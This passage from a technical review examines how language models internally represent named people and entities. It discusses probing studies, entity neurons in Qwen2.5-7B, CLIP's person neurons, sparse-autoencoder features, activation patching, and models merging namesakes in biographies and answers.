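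When the model had seen one biography per person, with the sentences always in the same order, a probe applied just after the name identified the employer only about 2 percent of the time. Accuracy stayed near that level until the token immediately before the employer, where it reached almost 100 percent. The model had attached the employer to the text in between. In effect, it had learned that someone born on 2 October 1996 who studied at MIT works at Meta. This is rather like a definite description, and the model could not use it when a question gave only the name.

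When each person had five differently worded biographies with shuffled sentences, probes for all six attributes were close to 100 percent accurate at the first position, before the text had mentioned any of them. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. Accuracy rose from 9.7 percent with a single biography per person to 96.6 percent with the five varied ones. This accuracy correlated closely with that of a second set of probes, which were given only the person's full name.

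A model can learn to recall facts about a person from a single biography if its training data also includes varied biographies of other people. When Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, accuracy for the original people, who still had one each, rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent. The models apparently learned a general way of attaching facts to names from the added biographies and applied it to the original people too.

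Because every full name is unique, these results can't show whether the model attached the facts to the name or to the person. The researchers drew each name from 400 first names, 400 middle names and 1,000 surnames, which allows 160 million combinations. Among 100,000 people, chance would have produced about 31 pairs with the same full name, but the researchers redrew names until there were none.

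### Recognising a name

A model's state at a name also reflects whether the model has anything to recall. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the cases in between. They then used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction received a score at the last token of the name:

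score = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

A direction might score well on basketball players alone, so the researchers chose the one with the highest minimum score across the four types. They found an "unknown" direction in the same way, with the subtraction reversed. The best directions were in the middle layers. The Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" activates the known direction, while "Turquoise Submarine" activates the unknown one.

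The researchers found these directions in the base model and tested them in the chat version, which sometimes declines to answer. When they added the unknown direction at the name and at the tokens that end the question, the 2-billion-parameter model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It also refused a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known direction reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The added vectors were about twice as long as the state they were added to, so a different intervention is more convincing. When the researchers altered the weights so that no component could write in the unknown direction, refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

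The directions seem to work partly by regulating the last stage of recall. Adding the unknown direction reduced later layers' attention to the name, even when the name was known, and adding the known direction increased it.

Recognising a name in this way is much less than knowing who has it. The same direction is active for LeBron James, San Francisco and "Yellow Submarine", so it doesn't distinguish between them. Kripke's person in the street might likewise recognise the name "Feynman" but be unable to tell Feynman from Gell-Mann. Text about an obscure man called Michael Jordan would presumably activate the known direction just as text about the famous one does.

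One example hints that spelling matters more here than the person meant. "Michael Joordan" activates the unknown direction, though most readers would take it as a misspelled reference to the player. But the labels also depended on whether the model recalled facts correctly, and a familiar spelling and available facts usually go together, so the direction could reflect either.

### Getting the name back

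If the state at the last name token fills up with attributes, some of the name might get lost. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested this by trying to regenerate the name from that state. They took the state at the last token of a name in a news text and fed it to the same model as if it were an ordinary input, along with a learned vector that prompted the model to write out the name. They trained only this vector.

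The models tested had up to 7 billion parameters, and the best one reproduced the whole name exactly in up to 65 percent of cases. Exact matches rose to 93 percent when the model was also given the original sentence. The 65 percent figure is a lower bound on how often the model could name the right thing, because the test counted "New York City" as a failure if the text had "NYC". States from the middle layers worked best. A name's frequency in the training text mattered more than its length in tokens.

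| What the model had to reproduce | From the state alone | With the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Names | up to 65% | 93% |
| Random three-token sequences | 9% | 19% |

Morand and colleagues take the random sequences as evidence that models have a specific mechanism for entities. The comparison in the first column is not quite fair, because a random sequence is probably rarer than a typical name, and rarity was the main obstacle for names too. Rarity is a weaker explanation for the second column, where the model only had to find a token in the text and copy it along with the two before it. It usually failed with random sequences but succeeded with names, which suggests that it can tell where a name begins and treats the name as a unit.

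The unit could be a stored spelling, an index for the man, or a set of facts that fit only him, since a model could regenerate "Kurt Gödel" from any of these. One example from the same study suggests slightly more than a stored spelling. In Phi-2, a model of about 3 billion parameters, the state at the end of "City of Lights" produced "City of Lights" at layer 6 and "Paris" at layer 26. Facts about the city could have led to "Paris" as easily as an index could.

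Another of their results supports the view that the state is a mixture. A linear map trained on only 50 landmarks converted a landmark's state into one from which the model named the right country 74 percent of the time. Averaging the states over all the tokens of a name made the name easier to regenerate but made this map less accurate. In the three-part sum h = n + f + p, averaging seems to strengthen the spelling n and weaken the facts f. The experiment cannot measure p.

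### Moving a state into another question

Activation patching seems like a more direct way to find out what a model's internal state for a name represents, since the experimenter can copy that state into another run and see what information carries over.

Chen and colleagues made the most careful measurements of this so far, in six models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In their worked example, they take questions about the programming language of a piece of software called SLIB, replace "SLIB" with "JDeveloper", the name of another piece of software, and record how the internal states change halfway up the model. Then they add that change to the model's internal states as it processes a question about who developed SLIB, leaving the text of the question unaltered. JDeveloper's developer is Oracle Corporation and its language is Java. They measure how far the added change shifts the model's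 relative preference between "Oracle Corporation" and "Java" as answers, and compare this with the shift from typing "JDeveloper" into the question.

If the two shifts matched, the transplant would work as well as retyping the name. In Qwen and Llama models, the transplant removed 38 to 51 percent of the error from predicting no shift. In Gemma models it removed 58 to 69 percent, but only when the input included the special start-of-text token they normally receive. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Wang and Xu in which replacing the subject's state had largely the same effect as replacing the word, even when the new state came from a question about a different attribute. The two studies measure different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

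A shift in preference isn't always a better answer. Suppose that the change moves the developer question three units towards "Oracle Corporation" and also moves the programming-language question one unit towards "Oracle Corporation", which is the wrong direction. If δ is each question's movement towards its own right answer, then δ₁ = 3 and δ₂ = −1, and

selective part = (δ₁ + δ₂)/2 = 1

shared part = (δ₁ − δ₂)/2 = 2

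The shared part pushes the model towards Oracle whatever the question. When the small models were given plain text, the transplant mainly reproduced this part. In Llama 3.2 1B, it reduced the overall error by 49 percent but increased the error in the selective part by about 11 percent. Much of what the transplant carried over was apparently a loose association between JDeveloper and Oracle.

The question does make some difference. Chen and colleagues recorded changes from neutral prompts such as "Tell me about X" and added the same change to both questions. This reduced the selective error in 60 to 83 of 99 groups of questions, depending on the model, and worked better than random changes of the same size. Since the added change was identical, the model must have drawn different answers from it depending on the question. This fits the 2023 account, in which the name's state has many attributes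 and the rest of the prompt selects one.

But it doesn't favour any of the three accounts of how a model represents a person, because the spelling, the facts and any index all move together. Later layers could look up the answer from the new name, read it from the new facts, or follow the new index to an attached fact.

In one case, Chen and colleagues line up the tokens of the names and add the change at the model's input. The change there contains only the new name's tokens, so adding it amounts to retyping the name and has exactly the same effect. Halfway up the model, the same method still removes 46 to 70 percent of the error. A transplant can therefore succeed even if the state represents only the name.

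## Neurons and features that respond to one person

Google DeepMind's team looked for neurons that each supplied everything a model had learned about one athlete, and found none for Michael Jordan. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Itay Yona and colleagues report many neurons of roughly this kind in another model, Qwen2.5-7B. They call them entity cells, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one person, such as one's grandmother. A neuron would be a very good candidate for a person index if it responded to Barack Obama under any name, responded to nobody else, and gave the model access to all its facts about him.

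### Finding the neuron

The researchers chose 200 popular entities from PopQA, a set of questions based on the Wikidata database. The 200 comprise 48 people, 82 places, 6 organisations and 64 other things, mostly films and television series. For each entity the researchers wrote prompts about different attributes, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. Some neurons are more active than others whatever the text, so they rescaled each activation by subtracting the neuron's mean over 399 general prompts and dividing by its standard deviation there. If z is the rescaled activation, a neuron's score for an entity is

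stability = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

The neuron with the highest score became the candidate for that entity's cell. To score well, a neuron has to respond strongly to the name, and about equally strongly whichever attribute the prompt mentions. It can also respond to other names, so a neuron that responded to every American president could get the highest score for Obama.

The score is also rather noisy. The researchers list 100 attributes but give the number of prompts per entity as two, and they acknowledge that this could make individual results unstable. Suppose one neuron's values of z are 10 and 8, and another's are 3.00 and 3.01. The first neuron responds about three times as strongly but scores 81/1 = 81. The second scores about 9/0.005 = 1,800 because its two values happen to be close. Qwen2.5-7B has more than half a million MLP neurons, so some such coincidences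 are likely.

For 198 of the 200 entities, the top candidate neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers, although the score does not favour early layers. The two exceptions were "Power" and "Saw", which are also ordinary words. This roughly matches the earlier finding that early MLP blocks add much of the information about a person at the last token of the person's name.

### Reversing the neuron and switching it on

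The candidate neuron for Obama is number 10,941 in layer 2. The researchers multiplied its activation by factors decreasing in steps from 1 to −3 and measured how well the model recalled facts about him. On their scale, 1 is normal recall and 0 is roughly the model's recall for a name it has never encountered. At −3, recall for Obama fell to 0.123, while recall for Donald Trump, the control, was 0.996.

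A factor of 0 would have silenced the neuron. A factor of −3 reverses its usual output and triples its strength, which could push the model's state away from Obama even if the model did not need the neuron. So the result shows that the neuron's output direction is closely tied to facts about Obama, but it is weaker evidence that the model needs the neuron to recall them. Trump is also a fairly easy control. Michelle Obama would have been a harder one, because she appears in so much of the same text as Barack Obama.

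Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed an automated version of this test, in which reversing the neuron had to substantially reduce recall for its own entity without disrupting the model in general. Neurons for people passed less often (26 of 48) than neurons for other entities (105 of 152).

The second experiment tested whether the neuron could supply Obama when the text didn't mention him. The researchers replaced his name with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the state at X to an average over many entities. Then they set the activation of Obama's neuron at that position to

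m + α(v − m)

where m is the neuron's average activation for entities, v is its usual activation for Obama, and α is a strength. They counted a success if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most probable next tokens. Even with the real names in place, the model met this standard on only 109 of 262 questions, so the researchers report results for those 109.

| State at X | Success on the 109 questions |
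|---|---|
| Average entity only | 1.8% |
| Average entity, with another entity's neuron switched on | 1.8% |
| Average entity, with the right neuron switched on | 63.3% |

Switching on a single neuron worked for 41 of the 79 entities, and switching on the top five worked for 42.

The researchers tried nine values of α for each entity, from 1 to 200, and kept the best, which they say may make the result optimistic. This selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If every attempt had an independent 1.8 percent chance of success, at least one of nine would succeed about 15 percent of the time, far less than 63 percent. A bigger concern is that when α is 200, the neuron's activation is 200 times as far from its average as it normally is for Obama. The model's behavior under that condition may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary text.

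### Helen of Troy and Atlético de Madrid

Yona and colleagues conclude that these neurons give access to an entity's identity rather than to a particular string of tokens. To support this, they changed how a name was written and searched for the top neuron again. For most spelling and phrasing variants of "Barack Obama", the search returned the same neuron, number 10,941. "FBI" and the bureau's full name also shared a neuron, as did "Paris" in several scripts.

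This is evidence against the simplest name-string account, since "FBI" shares no word with the full name. But the researchers show only one example of each kind of change, and only one of the three examples is a person. The variants are also associated with the same facts, so they can't distinguish a person index from a fact bundle.

The full list of 200 neurons is less favourable to the claim. Three neurons appear in it twice.

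| Neuron | Entities | Passed the ablation test |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, no. 17,460 | Troy; Helen of Troy | Troy only |
| Layer 2, no. 10,473 | Madrid; Atlético de Madrid | both |
| Layer 1, no. 7,726 | Japan; Empire of Japan | both |

In all three cases the two names end in the same word, and the researchers measured activations at the end of the name. So the neuron listed for Helen of Troy probably responds to the word "Troy" or to the city. It can't be an index for Helen if it is also the top neuron for a place. The ablation test supports this, since the neuron passed it for Troy but failed it for Helen.

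The Madrid neuron is a bigger problem for the identity claim because it passed the test for both a city and a football club. It may respond to the word "Madrid", or to the city and things associated with it. In either case, it would not be an index for one thing. The shared neuron for Japan is harder to interpret. An index for a country might well stay the same after a change of constitution, but a neuron that responds to the last word, which the names share, would give the same result.

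Mexico and New Mexico have different neurons, in layers 1 and 4, so at least some of these neurons respond to more than the last word of a name. "Jesus" and "Jesus in Islam" also have different neurons. If both phrases refer to one man, a neuron that indexes the person should be the same for both, though "Jesus in Islam" arguably names a topic in theology.

The neurons for David, Jacob, Paul and Peter all passed the ablation test, but they may respond to a common name rather than to one person. If the model has mostly learned facts about one famous Paul, reversing a neuron that responds to every Paul would damage its recall of those facts, just as reversing a neuron specific to him would. Georgia's only neuron raises a similar problem because it is in layer 1, which may be too early for the model to have distinguished the country from the US state.

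### An index or a key

A neuron that stored a single fact about Barack Obama, such as his birthplace, party or wife, would affect only that fact. These facts have little in common except that they are about him, so a neuron that affects many of them together seems to represent Obama himself. On the person-index account, the vector that this neuron writes at the end of "Barack Obama" is the index that later layers use to find facts about him.

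A model that represents people as bundles of facts would also need something like this to bring the bundle for Obama into its state when it reads his name. A neuron that detects the name and triggers the retrieval would be a natural way to do it. The neuron would act as a learned key, so reversing it would make all the facts harder to recall, and switching it on would bring many of them back. If the model had often seen a variant spelling in the same contexts, the variant could come to activate the same key. We would therefore expect all three of the main results in Qwen2.5-7B if the neuron were a key to a bundle.

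Even the injection result, where the name is missing from the text, is compatible with a version of the name-string account. If a neuron detects the words "Barack Obama", switching it on should have much the same effect as adding those words to the text.

Tests with a namesake or with changed facts could distinguish between the accounts, but the researchers ran neither. The closest they came to changing the facts was comparing the model with a version further trained to follow instructions. The top neuron was the same for 190 of the 200 entities. But that training presumably changed few of the facts the model had learned about anyone, so all the accounts predict this result.

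### Other models

The researchers ran the same search on seven models from five families, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The results were much weaker outside the Qwen family.

| Model | Passed ablation, of 200 | Of these, passed injection | Same neuron after a change of name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | most variants in the examples shown |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 50% |
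| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 40% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 30% |

The injection column counts entities, not questions. An entity passed if switching on up to five of its neurons restored at least 30 percent of the model's probability of answering correctly when it saw the real name, and if this beat both controls by a margin. In Qwen2.5-7B, 75 of the original 200 entities passed, compared with only 5 in Llama and 5 in Mistral. In OLMo, reversing a neuron also affected the control entity. In the newer Qwen3-8B, the comparison between Obama and Trump was noisier, so the researchers switched to London and Paris, which separated more cleanly.

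This may partly explain why DeepMind's team found nothing similar for Michael Jordan in a different model. The methods also differ, since DeepMind's team silenced neurons while Yona and colleagues reversed them. Silencing one neuron might have little effect in a model that spreads a person over many. As the researchers say, a search for the single best neuron is bound to miss a person whom the model represents with a combination of neurons.

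### Trump and his associates

A better-known set of person neurons comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues examined the part of CLIP that processes images and found neurons for Donald Trump, Jesus, Hitler, Lady Gaga and Spider-Man, among others. These neurons respond to photographs and drawings of the person and to pictures of the written name. In 2005, neuroscientists described human brain cells that behave in much the same way, including one that responded to the actress Halle Berry.

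Since the same neuron responds to a face and to a name, it can't be tracking a spelling, but it doesn't respond only to the person. The Trump neuron also responds, more weakly, to his vice-president Mike Pence, his adviser Steve Bannon, and "Make America Great Again" hats. An Obama neuron responds to Michelle Obama. Goh and colleagues labelled about 650 images that activated the Trump neuron to different degrees. Of those that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90 percent were related to Trump. Images of people with looser connections to him activated it less, roughly in order of how closely one would associate them with him. The researchers describe the neuron as a landscape of associations, with the person as "simply the tallest peak".

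For this reason, the researchers hesitate to call such cells grandmother neurons and prefer to think of them as topic detectors, which is closer to the fact-bundle account than to an index. The Spider-Man neuron responds to Peter Parker, his secret identity, but it also responds to the villains from the films, so its response to both names is not strong evidence that the model connects them to one individual.

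CLIP uses the Trump neuron's weaker responses as well as its strong ones, so a high threshold, which would count the neuron as standing for Trump only when it is very active, would leave out part of what it does. Most of the people CLIP can recognise have no neuron of their own, and CLIP represents them with a combination of other neurons. Pence's combination includes the Trump neuron. If a component helps to represent several people, its activity at a given moment doesn't show which of them the model is representing.

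CLIP can also recognise things for which nobody has found a neuron. OpenAI's researchers report that it can often identify a photograph as being from San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighbourhood, but they found neither a San Francisco neuron nor a simple combination of neurons for concepts such as "California" and "city". They suspect that the information lies along a direction in the model's activations that doesn't correspond to any single neuron.

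### Splitting a state into features

Sparse autoencoders, which Ferrando and colleagues used to find their "known" and "unknown" directions, are designed to find directions of this kind. Such a network rebuilds a model's state x from the entries in its dictionary of directions:

fᵢ = σ(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c

The first line gives the activation of each dictionary entry, where eᵢ is the pattern it detects and σ keeps most activations at zero. In the second line, dᵢ is the direction that the entry contributes to the rebuilt state x̂, and b and c are constants. Researchers often call an entry a feature. Training minimises

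loss = |x − x̂|² + λ · (penalty for active features)

The first term rewards an accurate copy. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes using many features at once and is often the sum of the activations.

With a large enough dictionary, some features respond to a single famous person. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) examined a feature that responds to references to Einstein in GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model than those in which researchers have looked for entity cells. To test whether such a feature was a basic unit of the model's representation or a compound, they trained a second autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions dᵢ that the first had learned. The meta-SAE rewrites each feature as a sum of a few more general components.

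The Einstein feature split into components for scientists, Germany and prominent people, among others. One decomposition by the same group also included components for astronomical terms, electricity and energy, and words that start with a capital E. In terms of h = n + f + p, this looks like several facts and a trace of the spelling, but no index.

The group ran a similar experiment with cities. GPT-2 Small's autoencoder had one feature for Tokyo and another for Paris. When the researchers switched off the Tokyo feature and switched on the Paris one, the model placed Tokyo in France and gave French as its language. When they changed the smaller components instead, they could make the model favour French and the euro for Tokyo while still placing the city in Japan. So the model seems to represent at least these attributes of Tokyo as parts that can be changed separately.

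### Why the index might not show

The Einstein result seems to support the fact-bundle account, but both autoencoders have biases that matter here.

Suppose GPT-2 had an index for Einstein, and its state for him was always the sum of four directions of length 1 at right angles to one another: the index, "scientist", "Germany" and "famous". An autoencoder could rebuild the state with four features, each with an activation of 1, for a penalty of 4λ. Or it could learn a single Einstein feature that points along the sum. The sum has length 2, so this feature would need an activation of 2, for a penalty of 2λ. Both options rebuild the state exactly, so training favours the single feature if the dictionary has room for it. That feature would include the three facts even though the model had a separate index for Einstein.

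Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) show in *A is for Absorption* that real autoencoders do this. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, one feature for words beginning with S did not activate on the word "short". Another feature, specific to "short", represented the first letter instead. Its direction was only slightly aligned with "begins with S", but its activation was large enough to compensate. When the researchers removed the part of its direction that meant "begins with S", turning off the feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer about the first letter. They call this absorption, and found it in every autoencoder they tested. An Einstein feature might absorb "scientist" in the same way, because Einstein is always a scientist.

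The second autoencoder, the meta-SAE, has the opposite bias, toward components that many features share. It described 49,152 features with 2,304 components, using about four for each feature, so an average component had to serve about 85 features. "Scientist" and "Germany" help describe many features, but a direction that belonged to Einstein alone would help describe only one, so training would probably not produce a component for it. That direction would end up in the part that the meta-SAE fails to reproduce. The meta-SAE accounts for only about 55 percent of the variation in the features' directions, and the rest could contain indexes, less common facts, or nothing of interest.

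The decomposition shows that the Einstein feature contains facts, but the feature may also contain something else. A researcher could subtract the components and test whether the remainder still affects the model's answers about Einstein. Even if it did, the remainder could encode a fact that nobody had listed.

### How many Einstein features?

It is also unclear in what sense the feature belongs to the model. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. A small autoencoder trained on a model that represents three colours and three shapes might learn six features, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one trained on the same model might learn nine, including one for blue squares, because it can then describe a blue square with one active feature instead of two. Similarly, a small autoencoder might describe Einstein using separate features for "famous", "German" and "scientist",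 while a larger one might have a feature just for him. The researchers conclude that the choice of autoencoder size is subjective and should depend on the task.

The features an autoencoder learns also depend partly on chance. The research group EleutherAI compared autoencoders that differed in their random starting point and described the learned features as somewhat arbitrary, though it notes earlier work in which one common type of autoencoder was quite stable. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the answer can depend on whether one compares the features' directions or their activations. Two features can have identical directions and never be active on the same text, or always be active together and have unrelated directions. If one feature responded to Einstein in texts about physics and another with the same direction responded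 to him in texts about politics, a comparison of directions would count one Einstein feature and a comparison of activations would count two.

More recent work on features for names has mostly used names that belong to nobody in particular. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes an autoencoder for 2,000 prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". The prompts used 16 first names, and the autoencoder learned features that were much more active when a particular name was the right answer than when it was the giver's name. The prompts contain no facts about Mary beyond the scene, and the training examples are not about any one Mary. The researchers took the states from the final position, where the model is about to write its answer, so a "Mary" feature there may represent little more than the next word. An autoencoder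 can apparently learn a clean feature for a name that doesn't refer to any particular person.

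## One name shared by several people

A feature for the name "Mary" could help a model predict the next word even if the model can't tell one Mary from another. To test whether it can, researchers need texts about several people or things that share a name. The name-string account predicts one state for all of them, so separate states would count against it.

### Sorting the mentions of Georgia

The main evidence from inside models comes from Sakata and colleagues' study of the two Georgias. They tested five models: GPT-2, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. They took sentences from ZELDA, a data set that links names in text to the entities they refer to. After they dropped entities with fewer than five mentions, roughly 164,500 sentences about 7,877 entities remained. About 30,000 of these sentences contained one of 602 names that referred to more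 than one entity in the data.

When a model processes "Georgia" in "Georgia borders Armenia", it has not yet read the words that show which Georgia is meant. The researchers therefore entered each sentence twice in a row and recorded the model's state at the last token of the name in the second copy, after the model had read the whole sentence once.

To score how well the entities separated, they averaged the states for each entity's mentions and assigned every mention to the nearest average. Suppose there are ten mentions of "Georgia", seven about the country and three about the US state:

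| | Nearest to the country's average | Nearest to the state's average |
|---|---|---|
| Country (7 mentions) | 4 | 3 |
| US state (3 mentions) | 1 | 2 |

Purity measures how uniform each group is. It adds up the largest number in each column, which gives 4 + 3 = 7 out of 10. Inverse purity counts the mentions that are nearest to their own entity's average, which gives 4 + 2 = 6 out of 10. The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

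F1 = 2 × 0.7 × 0.6 / (0.7 + 0.6) ≈ 0.65

Some names are harder than others. "Ohio" refers to the state 198 times in the data and to the Ohio River 12 times. "Oxford" refers to the city 26 times, the university 13 times, and a town in Mississippi and a parliamentary constituency 6 times each. The researchers measured this ambiguity as the entropy of the proportions,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

which is about 0.2 for "Ohio" and 1.2 for "Oxford" with natural logarithms. They then combined the F1 scores across levels of ambiguity into one figure, the area under the curve. At each model's best layer, this figure was between 0.8 and 0.9. In Llama-2 7B it rose from 0.38 at layer 0 to 0.81 at layer 1 and 0.87 at layer 8.

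The starting value is about the same as the score of artificial vectors that the researchers fixed at random for each name.

They also ran the opposite test, on entities with several names, and got figures of 0.66 to about 0.8. Llama-2 7B reached 0.82 in the early layers but fell to 0.64 by the last one, while its separation of namesakes stayed near its peak. The states for different names of one entity apparently become less similar again as the model prepares to predict the next word. The model's answers also varied more when an entity's names were less alike. For 20 organisations that each had similar names, the most common answer to questions such as when the organisation was founded made up 71 percent of answers on average, compared with 39 percent for 20 organisations that each had very different names.

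Sakata and colleagues don't report what share of the 7,877 entities are people. Many of their examples are places, companies and sports teams, so the results are only indirect evidence about named people.

### What random vectors score

These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Random vectors contain no information about any entity, but when they are 4,096 numbers long, like the states in Llama-2 7B, they score 0.99 on the full data. This happens because each entity's average includes the mention that the researchers are scoring. If every entity has n mentions, and each mention is a random vector of length 1, the expected squared distances are

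to its own average: 1 − 1/n

to another entity's average: 1 + 1/n

With five mentions, these are 0.8 and 1.2. Long random vectors give values very close to these, so almost every mention is nearest to its own average.

The researchers avoided this by reducing each state to 20 numbers, a length at which random vectors score 0.01 on the full data. They did so with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the correct labels to find the directions that best separate the entities. If they fitted those directions on the same sentences they scored, the directions may partly reflect chance features of those sentences. They describe a split between training and test data for a separate probe, which scored about 0.9, but not for the reduction or the clustering scores. The probe used the reduced states too, so its test sentences may also have influenced the directions. Any such overlap probably didn't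 inflate the results much, because there were about forty sentences for each of the 4,096 original dimensions.

A more serious problem is that random vectors score 0.67 on ambiguous names, even when the vectors are only 20 numbers long. This is presumably because each name has only a few bearers, so there are few wrong averages to be near. Sakata and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline is inflated, but the models' own scores could be inflated in the same way. Once the surrounding text makes each occurrence of a name slightly different, the score could rise from 0.38 towards 0.67 even if the differences had nothing to do with the bearer.

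GPT-2 seems to be an example. It scores 0.54 at layer 0, where the other four models score about 0.38. Unlike them, GPT-2 adds a vector for the token's position to its input, and the position of "Georgia" in a text is a poor guide to which Georgia the writer meant. The part of Llama-2 7B's rise that reflects the bearer may therefore be closer to 0.20 (from 0.67 to 0.87) than to 0.49 (from 0.38 to 0.87), which is still substantial. Researchers could measure it properly by comparing each mention with averages from other sentences.

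The researchers also ran a patching test. They took the state at a name in Llama-2 13B and pasted it over the X in the question "Does X refer to A or B?" The options were the right entity and the entity with the most similar state. After ten worked examples, the model chose correctly about 74 percent of the time with states from early layers, compared with 50 percent by chance. But in the researchers' examples the wrong option has a different name, such as San Francisco for San Diego or Nissan for Tesla, so the model could choose correctly using a state that represented only the spelling "San Diego". The test would be more informative if the options were two bearers of the same name, such as the two Georgias.

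### Clues that are also facts

A model that reads "Georgia borders Armenia" and "Georgia elected a new governor" can give the two Georgias different internal states by representing one as a neighbour of Armenia and the other as a place with a governor. The fact-bundle and person-index accounts therefore both predict the separation. Entering each sentence twice makes this confound worse, because the model has then read every fact in the sentence before it reaches the second mention of the name.

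The separation might not be specific to the name, because attention could spread a sentence's topic to all its later tokens. As a control, researchers could score the states at another word the sentences share, such as "the". If those states separated the sentences by which Georgia they mentioned just as well, that would show that the model encodes each sentence's topic, but not necessarily which place the name refers to.

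The choice of data also favours the models. The researchers dropped entities with fewer than five mentions, which removed many of the obscure ones. A model has learned the least about these and seems most likely to confuse them with better-known namesakes. The researchers note that their method can't detect a confusion with an entity that isn't in the data.

The results are therefore fairly good evidence that, after the first layer or so, models of up to 13 billion parameters represent more than the written name. They don't show that the additional part is an index.

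### A senator in two centuries

A model could have separate states for two people and still combine the people when it writes. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) documented such mixing in models that are now several generations old. It used AmbigBio, the set of 500 shared names from Wikipedia. For each name, a search system retrieved five passages, and a model wrote a biography from them. Llama-2-13b-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The first date belongs to a swimmer and the second to a man in American football. Each statement is true of someone called Dick Hanley, so a method that checks statements one at a time would rate the biography as fully accurate.

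Annotators read 100 biographies written by each of three models. They counted how many people a reader would think each biography described, and how many people its facts were actually about.

| Model | Apparent people per biography | Actual people per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 2.2 | 2.3 |

The models sometimes merged people whom the passage titles distinguished with a label in brackets, such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)". However, the instructions asked for a biography of "the person", which implies there is only one, so some of the merging may have come from following the instructions too closely.

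Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) asked direct questions instead in *AmbigDocs*. Their 36,098 questions concern entities of all kinds, and each comes with passages about different entities that share a name. Asked when Senator Grundy served in the United States Senate, Llama-2 7B answered that he served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838, attributing the terms of two senators, Joseph Grundy and Felix Grundy, to one man.

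Lee and colleagues call an answer merged if it combines facts about several people with the same name without properly distinguishing them. Each of the five models they tested, including GPT-4, gave merged answers 19 to 23 percent of the time. The models did much better when given a passage about only one of the people, so most of the difficulty was in telling them apart. Two worked examples reduced GPT-4's merged answers from 21 to 13 percent but made little difference to the other models. Evidently GPT-4 could already distinguish some of the people it had been merging, and only needed examples of a good answer.

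In both experiments, the model got its facts from passages in the prompt. The results show that these older models often combined people with the same name while reading and writing, but they don't show that the models had stored facts about different people under one name.

### Two people called Oghul Qaimish

Newer systems do much better when they have enough information. In *When Names Cross Scripts*, Chen and Zhang (2026) gave models pairs of personal names from records of the Mongol world and asked whether each pair referred to the same person. The models could also answer that the case was ambiguous. In the main test, the researchers asked 108 questions twice, first with only the names and their languages and scripts, then with evidence from historical sources, such as dates, relatives and offices. They tested three versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra, Luna and Sol), Gemini 3.7 Flash and the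 much smaller open model Qwen3-8B.

Five of the pairs were different people whose names the sources write identically, such as two people called Oghul Qaimish. Five models judged these pairs. They got none of the 25 decisions right when they had only the names, but when they also had the evidence, they got 24 right and abstained on the other.

The zero overstates how badly the models did, because abstentions counted as failures. In the overall results, Luna, Sol and Gemini gave no wrong answers when they had only the names, so they must have abstained on all five pairs. Terra gave three wrong answers across the 108 questions, so it must have abstained on at least two of the five. That makes at least 17 of the 25 decisions abstentions, which is a sensible response when given only two identical names. Qwen never abstained, so it must have merged all five pairs.

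In a third condition, Chen and Zhang removed the names and left only the evidence. The models still answered between 81 and 94 percent of the questions correctly. This result roughly measures how well facts alone can identify someone, which is the problem with Sakata and colleagues' sentences. A model with no index for either Oghul Qaimish could still answer correctly by detecting that the two sets of facts don't fit one life.

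Including the names may have made Qwen less accurate. It got 94 percent right with the evidence alone and 88 percent with the names included. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but all 13 of its errors with the names included were cases where it merged two different people. In ten of those cases, it had correctly distinguished them when the names were hidden.

Identical spelling can't have caused these errors, because Qwen got every pair with identical or nearly identical names right once it was given the evidence. In six of the 13 cases, its answers treated one name as an alias or transliteration of the other without support. What the model had learned about how names vary between languages seems to have outweighed the evidence it was given. The simplest name-string account doesn't predict this, but a model with any of the three kinds of state could make this mistake when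 comparing two names.

### The pull of the famous bearer

When a text offers few clues about who a name refers to, a model may treat it as the best-known person with that name. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, showed this for first names in GPT-2 and other models of that period. After "A new report from CNN says that Donald", the largest GPT-2 gave "Trump" a probability of 99 percent. When the prompt introduced Donald as the writer's best friend, "Trump" was still the most likely next word, at 34 percent.

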